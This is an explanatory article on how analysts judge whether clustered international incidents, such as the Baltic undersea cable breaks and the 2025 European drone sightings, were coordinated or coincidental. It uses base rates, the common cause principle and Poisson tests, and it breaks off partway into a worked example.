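# Telling coordinated manipulation apart from coincidence in simultaneous international crises

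## What a cluster of crises can mean

Sometimes several international crises break out within days of one another in places far apart. Intelligence analysts, and the governments they work for, then have to judge whether one hidden actor arranged them or the timing was a coincidence. Analysts call a judgement about who carried out or directed an event *attribution*. It usually starts with one event, but when there are several, analysts must first determine whether a single actor was behind them all.

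*Managing cross-theatre escalation* (Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, 2026) warns that governments that mistake opportunism for coordination may escalate too early, and that those that miss real coordination may respond late. The report presents the findings of a working group of European and Indo-Pacific security specialists, which met with NATO funding between November 2025 and April 2026. The group considered this problem central to crisis decision-making and called for careful assessment "rather than a presumption in either direction".

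### An invented week

Suppose a telecommunications cable on the floor of a northern sea is cut on a Monday. On Wednesday, soldiers from two states on another continent exchange fire across a disputed border. On Saturday, a third region, far from both, loses power for nine hours.

An *incident* is a single event on an analyst's list, with a date and a location. A *cluster* is a group of incidents that are closer together in time, place or kind than an observer expected. Because this depends on the observer's expectations, someone who underestimates how often cables break will see too many clusters. The *base rate* is how often such incidents happen in ordinary times.

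A *common planner* is an actor who directs several incidents, or a set of actors who agree on them in advance. Two governments that chose the week together count as a common planner even if neither gave the other orders, but merely disliking the same rival is not enough. *Coordinated manipulation* requires a common planner who hides that role in order to mislead or weaken others, so allies who announce simultaneous naval exercises are coordinating but not manipulating anyone.

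Coincidence is harder to define. In a definition given in MathWorld's *Coincidence*, the statisticians Diaconis and Mosteller call it a surprising concurrence of events that people perceive as meaningfully related, with "no apparent causal connection". The word "apparent" matters because events that count as a coincidence today may later be found to be linked. In *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, the philosopher Bhogal says a coincidence involves both a striking match and a particular causal structure behind it. Drawing the number 11 from each of three urns is a coincidence if the draws were blind, but not if someone had heated the 11s beforehand to find them by touch.

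Events can share a cause and still be a coincidence, although the traditional view holds that the parts of a coincidence have independent causes. Bhogal notes that this view cannot be literally right, because almost any two events share some ancestor, if only the big bang. Lando (2017), in *Coincidence and Common Cause*, argues against it more directly with an example in which a boy's ball bounces off a piano on one balcony and then off a piano on the next, striking the high A on both. One throw caused both notes, but it is still a coincidence that they match. Analysts can use a simpler working definition, under which incidents are coincidental if neither they nor anything behind them made them more likely to happen together. As the piano example shows, tracing two incidents to one source does not establish that anyone meant them to go together.

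### Six explanations

The most mundane explanation for the invented week is *chance*. A trawler snagged the cable, a patrol lost its way in fog, and a forty-year-old transformer gave out. In that case, a local cause fully explains each incident, and the older records contain similar weeks that nobody remarked on. If a port fire, a coup and a missing airliner would have struck the analyst just as much, then a striking week could have arisen by chance in a great many ways.

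The strain that three crises put on a government is also weak evidence against coincidence. Khrestin and Venable, in *How Revisionist States Turn Concurrency Into Strategic Advantage*, argue that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can together overload Western attention while each pursues its own aims. They write that this effect "does not require coordination".

A *reporting effect* is an apparent rise in incidents that comes from people looking harder or counting differently. After Monday's cable, newsrooms and ministries look for trouble, and a power failure that would have been regional news in another month gets counted as an international incident. Analysts can check for this effect using a record whose keepers did not change their habits, such as a grid operator's outage register. If that register shows an ordinary week, the apparent rise came from the reporting.

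*Shared conditions* are circumstances that make incidents more likely in many places at once without anyone arranging them. In a worldwide fuel shortage, for example, a tanker waiting at anchor for cargo might drag its anchor over the cable, smugglers running fuel across the border might draw patrols from both sides into the same valley, and a power station might use up its reserve. If the shortage explains these incidents, other places short of fuel should be suffering too, including places no plotter would care about.

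Research on civil war shows how hard it can be to identify the condition behind a cluster of crises, even with decades of data. Buhaug, Gleditsch and Tollefsen (2026) report in *Civil wars cluster around the Equator* that between 1991 and 2021 the share of countries in conflict fell steeply with distance from the Equator. Latitude can hardly start a war by itself, and it was no longer significant once the analysis included democracy and child mortality (the measure of development). But war also damages democracy and child health, so it remains unclear which causes which.

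In *imitation*, one incident prompts another by example, without any agreement between the actors. Saboteurs in the third region read about the cable on Tuesday, see that nobody has been punished for it, and attack a substation on Saturday. Imitation requires that the later actors knew of the earlier incident and had time to act on it. They may copy details that appeared in the press, including mistakes. Sequence alone is weak evidence of imitation. Stigler (2014), in *Assessing Causality in a Complex Security Environment*, recalls a US Navy captain who took the Arab Spring as proof that images of Iraqis voting had inspired the region. "We know it worked," the captain said. Stigler knew of no rebels in Tunisia, Egypt or Syria who had cited Iraq as their motive.

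Still, conflict does seem to spread. In *Contagion or Confusion*, Buhaug and Gleditsch asked whether civil wars cluster only because neighbouring countries resemble each other, and found a neighbourhood effect beyond what the countries' own characteristics explain. One possible cause is that people follow the example of a war next door. Another is that weapons and fighters cross the border, which requires no imitation.

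*Opportunism* means using a crisis one did not cause. One of the border states pushes its patrols forward on Wednesday because the power that usually restrains it has its navy and ministers busy with the cable. *Opportunistic Aggression in the Past and Lessons for Today* (Costlow 2025) describes American officials' worry during the Korean War that the Soviet Union would strike elsewhere while the undersized US military was tied up on the peninsula. Opportunism is the explanation most easily confused with a plan, because its timing does depend on the other crisis. The APLN group faced this difficulty with North Korea's shipments of munitions and troops to Russia, which some observers read as opportunism and others as evidence of deeper integration between the two governments.

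The last possibility is a *common planner*. In the invented week, a state that wants its rivals distracted has paid a ship's master to drop anchor over the cable, armed a militia on the border, and kept intruders inside the grid's control system since spring. The dates of preparation are the evidence to look for, because a planner gives orders before Monday, not after it as an opportunist would.

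People too readily explain simultaneous crises as coordinated. Heuer (1999) describes a tendency to see other governments' actions as centrally directed in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which grew out of articles for CIA analysts, in the chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*. The political scientist Robert Jervis had already described much the same tendency in *Hypotheses on Misperception*. Heuer thinks it arises partly because a plan makes a coherent story. It also arises because blunders, garbled orders and quarrels between ministries seldom leave evidence that analysts can get in time, and the full account often has to wait for memoirs and opened archives.

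### Planted evidence and mixtures

Any of the six can come with planted evidence. The best-known form is the *false flag*, which makes one actor's work look like another's, as when the planner leaves a third state's naval equipment beside a severed cable. Deception can also follow an incident that nobody planned. After an accident, a rival may circulate a forged order that blames it on an enemy. A militant group may claim a power failure it had nothing to do with, in order to look strong. So a forgery proves that somebody wanted to deceive people about an incident, but not whether anybody arranged it.

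More than one explanation can apply to the same week. A planner may have arranged the cable break and the clash, while the transformer failed of old age. Even when the only issue is which incidents belong together, three incidents allow five answers: all separate, all together, or any one of three pairs with the remaining incident on its own. Ten incidents allow 115,975. "Was the week coordinated?" is a poor question because a yes implies that the transformer failure was planned, and a no implies that the cable break was not. *Over-attribution* is crediting a common planner with incidents that planner did not cause, and it can happen even when the planner is real. A planner may also deliberately strike during the fuel shortage, because a cable that breaks then will look like another one damaged by a dragged anchor.

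### Reichenbach's principle of the common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the reasoning behind much of this an exact form in *The Direction of Time*, which came out in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out as follows. Let A and B be two kinds of event. If they have nothing to do with each other, they occur together with probability P(A)P(B). Suppose they occur together more often than that:

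P(A and B) > P(A)P(B)

Then either A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier third factor C causes both. In the case of a third factor, C meets four conditions, in which the upright bar means "given":

- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C)P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C)P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The inequalities mean that C makes each event more likely. The equalities mean that once we know whether C happened, learning about A doesn't change the probability of B. In Reichenbach's phrase, C *screens off* A from B.

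Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat together and sometimes share bad food. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is bad on one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 0.17 of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289 of nights. Because they share food, both are ill on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073 of nights, about two and a half times as many.

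C need not be a person. Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes an example from Reichenbach, in which two lamps go out at once and we look for a blown fuse. It also quotes one from Bertrand Russell, in which several middle-aged women in different parts of the country had married, insured their lives in their husbands' favour, and died in the bath. The common origin was a Mr. Smith, who was hanged. The fuse and Mr. Smith are both examples of C, and we cannot tell from the probabilities alone which kind of cause is present.

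The six explanations fit into this scheme. Under chance, there is no excess of joint occurrences to explain. Under imitation and opportunism, one incident helps to cause another. Shared conditions and a common planner are each a C, but only the planner has intentions. In a reporting effect, C is the observers' attention, which causes the records and not the incidents. It is also easy to conclude that A caused B when C caused both. In Stigler's example, an investigator sees that pilots often eject from fighters that crash and concludes that the ejections caused the crashes, when a mechanical failure usually explains both.

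The common cause principle concerns kinds of event over many occasions, whereas the invented week happened once. Even in the theatre troupe, where every probability is known, there is a 0.877 probability that the food was bad on a night when both actors are ill, so on roughly one such night in eight the food was fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* shows that a common cause with probability 1 produces no correlation. A forty-year feud between two powers therefore cannot by itself explain why the crises clustered in this week, because the feud was there in the quiet weeks too.

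Trends can mislead too. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so high years for one tend to be high years for the other. Hofer-Szabó works through an eight-year table of such data. Both series are above their averages at the same time in half the years, but if they were independent, this would happen in only a quarter. The correlation disappears if we look instead at whether each rose from one year to the next, because both always rose. Two regions that lay more cable and install more sensors every year will produce the same misleading correlation in their incident counts.

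The principle is most useful for explaining what remains after an analyst has allowed for a known cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a week of fuel shortage a cable breaks with probability 0.3 and the power fails with probability 0.4. If the shortage is the only link between them, both should happen in about 12 of every 100 shortage weeks. If both happen in 25, a second common cause would explain the excess. That cause might be a planner, or it might be something the analyst overlooked, such as winter storms.

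### Three questions, and the order of work

A cluster of crises raises three questions: whether anything links the incidents, whether that link is a plan, and whose plan it is. The APLN group saw the greatest danger of confusion just after a triggering event, when officials are short of information and may assume the incidents are coordinated because they happened together, without first asking whether anything links them.

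To judge whether anything links the incidents, investigators can check how often such events occur in ordinary times and test whether they are bunched more than chance allows. A positive result rules out chance and, if events were counted consistently, the reporting effect. The link could still be a common cause, like the fuse, or a plan, like Mr. Smith's. Whether it is a plan depends on sequence and detail, such as when preparations began, whether the actors were in touch beforehand, and whether the same trouble struck places of no use to a plotter. Close resemblance between incidents can also point to a plan, as the matching pattern of marriage, insurance and bath did in Smith's case. Such resemblance is separate evidence from a correlation in Reichenbach's sense. To learn whose plan it is, investigators need attribution evidence, such as payments, orders, intercepted messages or equipment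 that few possess.

An answer to one question does not carry over to the others. A ship's master who confesses to taking a ministry's money settles who cut the cable and leaves the border clash where it was. Sometimes the order reverses, and a captured document that directs both the cutting and the clash answers all three questions at once, provided nobody forged it. Without such luck, the work runs roughly like this:

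1. List the incidents by a rule written beforehand, and establish the base rate.
2. Test whether they cluster more than chance and changes in reporting would allow.
3. Compare the dates and details with what shared conditions, imitation, opportunism and a common planner would each lead one to expect.
4. Look for evidence that ties particular incidents to one actor, and for signs that somebody planted it.
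5. Weigh the explanations against one another, incident by incident, and state how confident the judgement is.
6. Choose measures that make sense while the cause is still in doubt, which in a real crisis usually means starting on this step before finishing the others.

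## Listing the incidents and setting the base rate

An analyst who lists only incidents already blamed on one country will find that country behind all of them. Many published counts work this way. *More of the Same* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism think tank in the Netherlands, updates a list of Russian attacks and plots in Europe since 2022. The list reached 151 entries and, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026), includes only cases that investigations or other evidence "confidently" tie to Moscow. *Protecting Critical Undersea Infrastructure* (Loorents and McNamara, 2026) cites a US Helsinki Commission report of 150 confirmed or suspected Russian operations against NATO members between 2022 and 2024. The totals are close, but the second includes suspected operations and stops more than a year earlier, so they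 don't corroborate each other. Neither list can show whether Russia was behind a wider set of incidents, because the compilers included only incidents already attributed to Russia or suspected to be Russian.

### A rule that leaves out the cause

Analysts should write the inclusion rule before looking at the incidents. They should specify which types of event count, the area and period, the minimum severity, and the records to search, and they should record the cause in a separate column. For the Baltic Sea, the rule might include every case in which a seabed cable or pipeline lost service or was physically damaged from January 2023 to January 2026, regardless of owner or cause.

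Even that rule may be biased by its start date. People start the Baltic count in 2023 because the first famous anchor drag happened that October, and starting a period with a striking event makes incidents look more frequent. Starting in 2022 would include the explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which are a different type of event. A fairer period would start a decade earlier, if the records exist.

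An incident list can easily include duplicates. Newspapers may report the same cable break under different cable names, and ships change their names too. One sanctioned tanker that French forces seized in 2025 has sailed as the Pushpa, the Kiwala and the Boracay, so an analyst who matches incidents by ship's name could count it three times.

Each entry also needs two dates, one for the event and one for any judgement about who caused it. The Associated Press keeps a map of incidents that Western officials link to Russia, its proxies or Belarus. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the map showed one arson or explosives plot for 2023, 26 for 2024 and, by late December, six for 2025. Sabotage may well have risen and then fallen, but the fall may also partly reflect unfinished investigations, because a plot is added only after an official makes such a link. The ICCT's update added 41 incidents and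 named new perpetrators for attacks from before the summer of 2025. A fair comparison would use the map's 2024 count as it stood at the end of 2024 and its 2025 count as it stood at the end of 2025.

### The Baltic cable breaks

Most of the dates below come from a Reuters chronology in Malay Mail (2026). *Russia’s shadow fleet presents a sustained hybrid war threat at sea* (2026), by ACLED, which records conflict events, adds a break in February 2025. *Former intel official* (2026), by the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT, adds two cuts in Baltika, a cable owned by the Russian company Rostelecom.

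| Date | Lines damaged | Ship investigated | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 October 2023 | Balticconnector gas pipeline, two telecoms cables, Baltika | NewNew Polar Bear | Damage charge dropped in Hong Kong |
| 17–18 November 2024 | Two telecoms cables | Yi Peng 3 | Swedish inquiry inconclusive |
| 25 December 2024 | Estlink 2 power cable, four telecoms cables | Eagle S | Case revived on appeal, no trial yet of the facts |
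| 26 January 2025 | Latvia–Sweden telecoms cable | Vezhen | Accident, according to Swedish prosecutors |
| February 2025 | Finland–Germany telecoms cable | None identified | Unexplained |
| February 2025 | Baltika | None named | Unexplained |
| 30 December 2025 | Estonia–Sweden telecoms cable | None named | Unexplained |
| 31 December 2025 | Two Finland–Estonia telecoms cables | Fitburg | Captain and boatswain convicted, verdict not final |
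| 2 January 2026 | Lithuania–Latvia telecoms cable | A ship boarded at Liepaja | No evidence against the ship |

The table lists eighteen damaged lines but names only five ships. ACLED says that four cables were damaged in the Baltic after the start of 2025, while the table has seven, because ACLED counts the Fitburg's two cables as one and leaves out Baltika and the Estonia–Sweden cable. TelecomTV's *World’s submarine comms cables under greater threat than ever* counts four Baltic incidents and eight damaged cables in 2024 and 2025, so the choice of unit alone can double the figure. Cable counts are useful for planning repairs, but a test for coordination should count voyages, because a single dragging anchor can cut several cables.

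Near misses belong on the list too. In May 2025 Polish authorities saw the tanker Sun circling SwePol, a power cable to Sweden, until a patrol aircraft drove it off. Dragging an anchor or chain over a cable without breaking it is a less obvious near miss. The Fitburg dragged its chain over nine cables and a gas pipeline and broke two of the ten. If that ratio is at all typical, most ships that drag an anchor across a single cable leave it working and never appear in the news.

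### What investigators and courts found

On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court jailed the Fitburg's Russian captain for three and a half years and its Azerbaijani boatswain, who was responsible for the anchor, for two years and ten months. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reports that the court held that both acted intentionally while the ship dragged a chain and part of an anchor for around 130 km. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), in Finnish, gives the court's reasoning. The anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg, and its lock worked. The drag mark reached back to the edge of Russian territorial waters, so someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left those waters. The crew raised it only after the Finnish authorities noticed it and told them. The court concluded that the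 aim was to do society as much harm as possible.

The prosecutors did not allege that the captain ordered the anchor down or that the boatswain helped lower it. The court convicted them because it concluded that they must have known about the anchor and sailed on anyway. Neither report of the judgment mentions an instruction from anyone ashore. Both men deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal. The Insider's *Finnish court sentences captain and boatswain of ship that damaged underwater cables* (2026) notes that the verdict is not yet in force. For now the right entry is "deliberate, first instance", with the column for who directed it left empty.

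The Eagle S case shows why the outcome column needs care. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) explains that a Finnish court dismissed the case in October 2025 because it found that it had no jurisdiction. The court treated the damage as an "incident of navigation", which under the UN law of the sea only the ship's flag state or the crew's home countries may prosecute. The dismissal did not clear anyone, and the Reuters chronology is wrong to give lack of evidence as the reason.

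An appeals court reversed that ruling in August 2026. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the court accepted the anchor may first have dropped by accident. But when the Finnish authorities called, the crew falsely said that both anchors were up and secured. The ship then sailed on for about 90 km and cut four more cables. A list with one cause per voyage cannot record that an accident became something else, so it should allow a separate cause for each break.

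Other cases ended without a finding on cause. *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (Mok, 2026) reports that Hong Kong prosecutors dropped the criminal damage charge against the NewNew Polar Bear's captain on 18 November 2026 because they could not locate key witnesses. He was fined about US$500 for breaking navigation rules, and his lawyers maintained that the damage was accidental. The German Marshall Fund's *Tensions Under the Baltic Sea* reports that in the Yi Peng 3 case, China let investigators from four countries inspect the ship but kept the Swedish prosecutor off it. A finding of "no conclusive evidence" is less informative when the investigator could not board the ship.

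So for the five named ships there is one finding of accident, one conviction under appeal, and three open questions.

### How often cables break anyway

The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body, estimates that telecommunications cables suffer around 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide. Accidents, mostly with fishing gear and ships' anchors, cause 70–80% of them. TeleGeography's *Is It Sabotage?* reports an average of 199 faults a year from 2010 to 2023, or nearly four a week. In a separate paper, the ICPC attributes about 60 faults a year to dragged anchors.

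To calculate a rate, analysts divide the number of incidents by *exposure*, the amount of cable, traffic or time in which something could go wrong. The world's telecoms cables grew from 1 million km in 2014 to about 1.7 million km in 2025 while the number of faults stayed level, so yearly faults per million km fell from 150–200 to roughly 90–120.

These figures are harder to apply to the Baltic. The table has sixteen telecoms lines in a little over three years, about five a year. If anchors caused them all, one small sea accounts for around a twelfth of the world's anchor faults. That share is less alarming than it sounds, because much of the world's cable lies in deep ocean where no anchor reaches, while the Baltic is shallow and crowded. The useful comparison is with the Baltic's own earlier years. The Internet Society reports that the main Estonia–Sweden cable went live in 1995 and showed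 no sign of having needed a repair until an anchor damaged it in 2023. This is evidence against the idea that such breaks were always routine, but it is weaker than it seems. A cable that survives 28 years could still have a yearly fault risk of up to about one in ten, and ten such cables would together have roughly one fault a year.

Newspaper archives cannot fill the gap, because most faults never reach the news. Traffic switches to another route and customers notice nothing. Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* cites a count of 237 publicised faults worldwide from 2015 to 2024. At the ICPC's rate, between 1,500 and 2,000 occurred, so the public heard of about one in seven. Anyone who compares press reports from 2015 with those from 2025, when reporters were watching for Baltic breaks, will find a surge even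 if faults were no more frequent. Databases compiled automatically from news stories have the same weakness. Operators' repair logs are better evidence, for the same reason as the grid operator's outage register in the invented week. The ICPC's yearly figures cover only telecoms cables, so there is no comparable base rate for Estlink 2 and the Balticconnector.

### Accident or pattern

In March 2026 Lithuanian intelligence concluded that deliberate actions by Russian ships had not caused the Baltic incidents of 2023 to 2025. Mindaugas Mažonas of military intelligence said investigations had found that the incidents were accidental and that storms had caused some of them (LRT, 2026). He added that early reports often come from outside the intelligence services and can mislead. The head of Lithuania's State Security Department agreed, but said that his agency had not run the investigation and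 that he did not know its methods in detail.

Andres Vosman, a former deputy director of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, had reached a similar view in January. He blamed most of the recent incidents on much heavier traffic towards Russia, ships in poor condition, less competent crews, more infrastructure on the seabed, and greater public attention. In the previous section's terms, the state of the ships and crews is a shared condition and the attention is a reporting effect. Vosman also thought that Moscow needs a calm Baltic for its exports, though he would not rule out that one part of the Russian state might be acting without another's knowledge. The cuts to Rostelecom's cable fit his account, since accidents can damage Russian cables too.

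Finland's Defence Command was more pessimistic in its annual review that same month. It expected Russia to "persist in its ambitions" to damage Baltic undersea infrastructure, according to Chronicle.lu (2026), citing Reuters. The intelligence chief, Major General Pekka Turunen, conceded that nobody had found a "smoking gun" linking a state to the recent incidents. But he thought it was unusual to have so many, and said of the large increase since 2023 that "the change is real."

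In The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage*, officials elsewhere in Europe said that briefings had shown no spike in cable faults relative to the growth in traffic, which seems to contradict Turunen. Both statements could be true if Turunen meant the number of incidents and the officials meant the rate per ship, or if he was counting known incidents and they were counting all faults, including those never made public. The officials declined to share their figures, so outsiders cannot tell which it is.

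Public data on ship traffic can support either sabotage or accident as an explanation. ACLED cites the maritime intelligence company Windward, which found that 2,313 Russian-affiliated ships visited the Baltic in the year to February 2025, and that ships drifting without apparent purpose rose by 849% in Finland's economic zone. The same ships switched off or lost their tracking signals more than 16,000 times, six times the baseline. A ship that drifts with no signal may be scouting a cable, or it may be an old tanker hiding sanctioned oil while it waits for a berth, and either would raise the risk of a cable break.

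Critics of the accident theory told The Record that the repetition showed a pattern, and some suspected that fear of a wider conflict with Russia had shaped the intelligence assessments. Their strongest point came from a German navy captain, who said the anchor and chain of a ship like the Eagle S weigh over 100 tonnes, and that dragging them takes considerable engine power and makes a great deal of noise. One official replied that a lazy master may prefer not to argue with the crew about going forward in foul weather. An ICPC paper adds that on large ships, especially those with the bridge far aft, the crew may not notice at once that an anchor has dropped. It cites a ship that dragged its anchor for around 180 miles in 2008 and damaged six cables.

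That example shows that a long accidental drag is possible, but it comes from an ICPC list of seven egregious cases worldwide. The Baltic had three long drags in 27 months: more than 80 km by the NewNew Polar Bear, about 90 km by the Eagle S and 130 km by the Fitburg. An exact comparison isn't possible because the ICPC list was illustrative rather than a full count. Still, the length of the Baltic drags looks harder to explain away than the number of broken cables, and greater press attention cannot account for it.

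If the Fitburg verdict survives appeal, the Lithuanian finding was wrong about at least one incident in its period. The verdict does not contradict the narrower claim that Estonia's two security services made in 2025, that Russian intelligence had not orchestrated the breaks.

### Why repetition does not rule out accident

The German Marshall Fund's article, written after the Eagle S case, argued that as incidents recurred "the statistical probability of repeated accidents has narrowed". Many people reason the same way, accepting one dragged anchor as bad luck but not several. This reasoning depends on the assumption that the accident rate from the quiet years still holds.

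Suppose, with invented numbers, that ships make 40,000 voyages a year across a sea's cables and that a well-kept ship accidentally drags its anchor over a cable once in 200,000 voyages. That would cause 0.2 accidents a year, or one every five years. Now suppose sanctions shift 4,000 of those voyages to badly kept ships that have such an accident once in 4,000 voyages. The remaining 36,000 voyages cause 0.18 accidents a year and the badly kept ships cause one, for a total of 1.18. Accidents become about six times as common with no change in the amount of traffic. Over three years, an observer should expect three or four accidents, but would expect fewer than one using the old rate.

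The German Marshall Fund also observed that all three suspect ships had sailed from Russian ports. This observation has a similar weakness, because it would be true whether the cause was sabotage on Russia's behalf or accidents in a fleet of worn-out ships that mostly serves Russian ports.

None of this shows that the accident rate did rise sixfold. Estimating the new rate from the breaks themselves would assume they were accidents, which is what needs to be shown. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as port inspectors' reports on anchor gear, insurance claims for lost anchors, and records of groundings and collisions among the same ships. Their record in other shallow waters would help most. Vosman's explanation becomes much stronger if the same fleet drags anchors over cables everywhere it sails, and much weaker if it does so only in the Gulf of Finland. Even a high accident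 rate would not clear any particular captain, as the Fitburg case suggests.

### The drone sightings of autumn 2025

The wave of drone reports at European airports and bases in autumn 2025 was much harder to count than severed cables, because a severed cable leaves damage that investigators can examine, while a light over a runway usually leaves nothing. Several Danish airports closed in September, and Munich stopped flights in October.

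ACLED lists 54 suspected drone incidents for 2025 and only two for 2026 up to its report in May. Most are sightings with an unknown launch point, and only a small subset has a strong link to a particular ship. The only drone launch from a ship that ACLED counts as verified came in February 2026, months after the autumn wave, when Swedish forces jammed a drone from a Russian military intelligence vessel near a French aircraft carrier. The list covers only incidents within 150 km of the coast, so it excludes Munich.

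At least one set of airport closures has an ordinary explanation. Vilnius airport suspended operations four times in the week of 21–27 October because of balloons that smugglers had sent from Belarus, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *They came from the east* (2025). Lithuania closed its border with Belarus in response, so the closures mattered politically, but they do not belong in a count of drone incidents. The same article sorts suspected Russian incursions into airspace violations, finds of combat drone wreckage, and suspected surveillance of critical infrastructure. It counts at least 15 violations of EU airspace from August 2025, five of them by manned Russian military aircraft. The sorting is useful because the strength of the evidence varies widely between groups. Wreckage is physical proof, while a report of surveillance may rest on what one guard saw, so a combined total would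 make the weakest reports seem as credible as the strongest.

Publicity affects the weakest reports most. The Finnish Defence Command review that called the change at sea real also reported an increase in suspicious incidents around the command's troops and exercises on land. The command thought the most likely reasons were greater vigilance and a lower threshold for reporting, though some cases were genuine intelligence-gathering. Turunen said these incidents included drones.

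The same thing probably happened around airports. After the Danish closures, more people were watching the sky, and a duty manager who would have ignored a distant light in August had good reason to stop flights in October. Each closure made headlines, which led more people to watch. Reports can therefore rise much faster than confirmed drones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an airport receives 10 reports in a month and confirms two drones, then receives 60 after a scare nearby and confirms three.

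A count of sightings is therefore of little use without the number confirmed. For airports, the equivalent of the repair log is a detector installed before the scare and not adjusted since. The sharp fall in early 2026 needs the same caution. ACLED suggests that the cause could be a seasonal lull, a switch to other methods, or better European defences, but people may also have been watching the sky less.

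### What the Eurovision database can illustrate

*Sabotage, drones and airspace violations* (Flannery and Lopez Garrido, 2026) describes a database of hundreds of incidents in 17 countries between 1 April and 15 October 2026. Journalists from 17 European public broadcasters compiled it. Police, security agencies or other public officials had linked each incident on the database's map to Russia, directly or indirectly. The journalists checked these incidents against open sources and recorded each incident's type and the strength and source of the attribution. They left out cyberattacks, influence operations and spying by trained officers.

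The database is a good illustration of the methods that officials attribute to Russia, including airspace violations, sabotage by cheaply hired "disposable" agents, and using migrants to put pressure on a border. Because the compilers graded each attribution, a reader can separate cases with strong evidence from cases that rest on an official's remark.

A list that includes only incidents officially linked to Russia cannot test whether Russia is behind Europe's unexplained fires, drones and cable breaks. It also cannot show that incidents are increasing, because the list can grow when police simply get better at finding links. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 400 warehouse fires every six months, and that police link 12 of them to Russia in the first half-year and 24 in the second because they have become better at searching suspects' phones. The list would double even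 though the number of fires stayed the same.

Comparing this list with earlier ones would not help much. *Playing with fire*, from the same network, Eurovision News Spotlight, covered close to 80 incidents in Europe from the start of 2024. Moldova's government alone reported 84 drone incursions in 2026 up to late September. A comparison of "close to 80" with "hundreds" would mostly reflect a change in what the journalists were collecting.

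The map is also limited for studying timing, because many of its points stand for several incidents of the same kind that happened close together. This keeps the map readable but hides the bunching that a test for clusters needs to measure. A researcher would have to go back to the date of each incident.

ACLED's 2026 report openly assumes that cable damage, drone flights, ship seizures and Russian naval moves are "a single connected campaign". Its list therefore extends beyond proven sabotage, including the Vezhen cable break, which prosecutors had ruled accidental, and the ship Sun's circling of an undamaged cable. The report's conclusion that Europe faces a campaign that operates as a system depends partly on that starting assumption.

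Both lists would be far more useful if they also included, for the same countries and dates, the warehouse fires that police put down to wiring, the drone reports that turned out to be aircraft, and the unpublicised cable faults. A researcher could then check whether the incidents linked to Russia differ from the rest in timing, target or method.

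## Testing whether incidents cluster more than chance allows

Analysts who have a list of incidents and a base rate can calculate how much clustering chance alone would produce. They start from a *null model*, a precise description of how incidents would occur if nothing connected them. They then calculate the *p-value*, which is how often that model would produce a cluster at least as striking as the one they found. Researchers conventionally call a result *significant* when the p-value is below 0.05.

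### The Poisson model

The usual null model is the *Poisson process*, in which incidents occur at a steady average rate and no incident makes another more or less likely. If a period contains m incidents on average, the probability that it contains exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1.

Unconnected incidents that occur at a steady rate are still unevenly spaced. At 24 incidents a year the average gap is 15 days, but under the model about 18% of gaps are shorter than three days and 14% are longer than thirty. The record therefore contains clusters and long gaps, and people look for a reason for both.

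During the German flying-bomb attack on London in 1944, people often said that the bombs were landing in clusters. In *An Application of the Poisson Distribution* (1946), the actuary R. D. Clarke tested this claim on 144 square kilometres of south London where the average density of hits was nearly constant. He divided the area into 576 squares of a quarter of a square kilometre each and counted the hits in each one. There were 537 hits, an average of 0.932 per square. From that average, the Poisson formula gives the number of squares expected to have no hits, one hit, two hits and so on if the bombs fell at random.

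| Hits in a square | Squares observed | Squares expected (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229 | 226.7 |
| 1 | 211 | 211.4 |
| 2 | 93 | 98.5 |
| 3 | 35 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 1.6 |

If the bombs had clustered, more squares than expected would have had either no hits or many, and fewer would have had one or two. Clarke measured the fit with the chi-squared test. For each row, he squared the difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count, and added up the results. The total was 1.17, and bombs falling at random would give a total at least that large 88% of the time. The mathematician William Feller reprinted the figures in his probability textbook and commented that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as regularity or tendency to cluster".

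The observed column adds up to 537 hits only if the single square in the last row took seven. Under the Poisson formula, the chance that at least one of the 576 squares would take seven or more is about 3%. So a Londoner who started from that square could have reported a significant cluster in the same data that Clarke found to be random.

The choice of area mattered too. *The flying bomb and the actuary* (Shaw and Shaw, 2019) repeated the test with hits from the London County Council's bomb damage maps. It again found a good fit in south London, but north London had fewer hits. A test of the whole city would have mixed areas with high and low rates, which produces more empty squares and more heavily hit squares than a single uniform rate would, even if the bombs are unconnected.

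Germany launched all of these bombs deliberately, but their impact points still passed a test for randomness because the weapon often missed London altogether and could not be aimed at one half-kilometre square rather than the next. A random pattern therefore doesn't prove that nobody arranged the incidents.

### Four incidents in a week

Suppose analysts follow 12 regions that each average two incidents a year (these numbers are invented). That makes 24 a year, or 24 × 7/365 = 0.46 a week. Now suppose four incidents happen within seven days.

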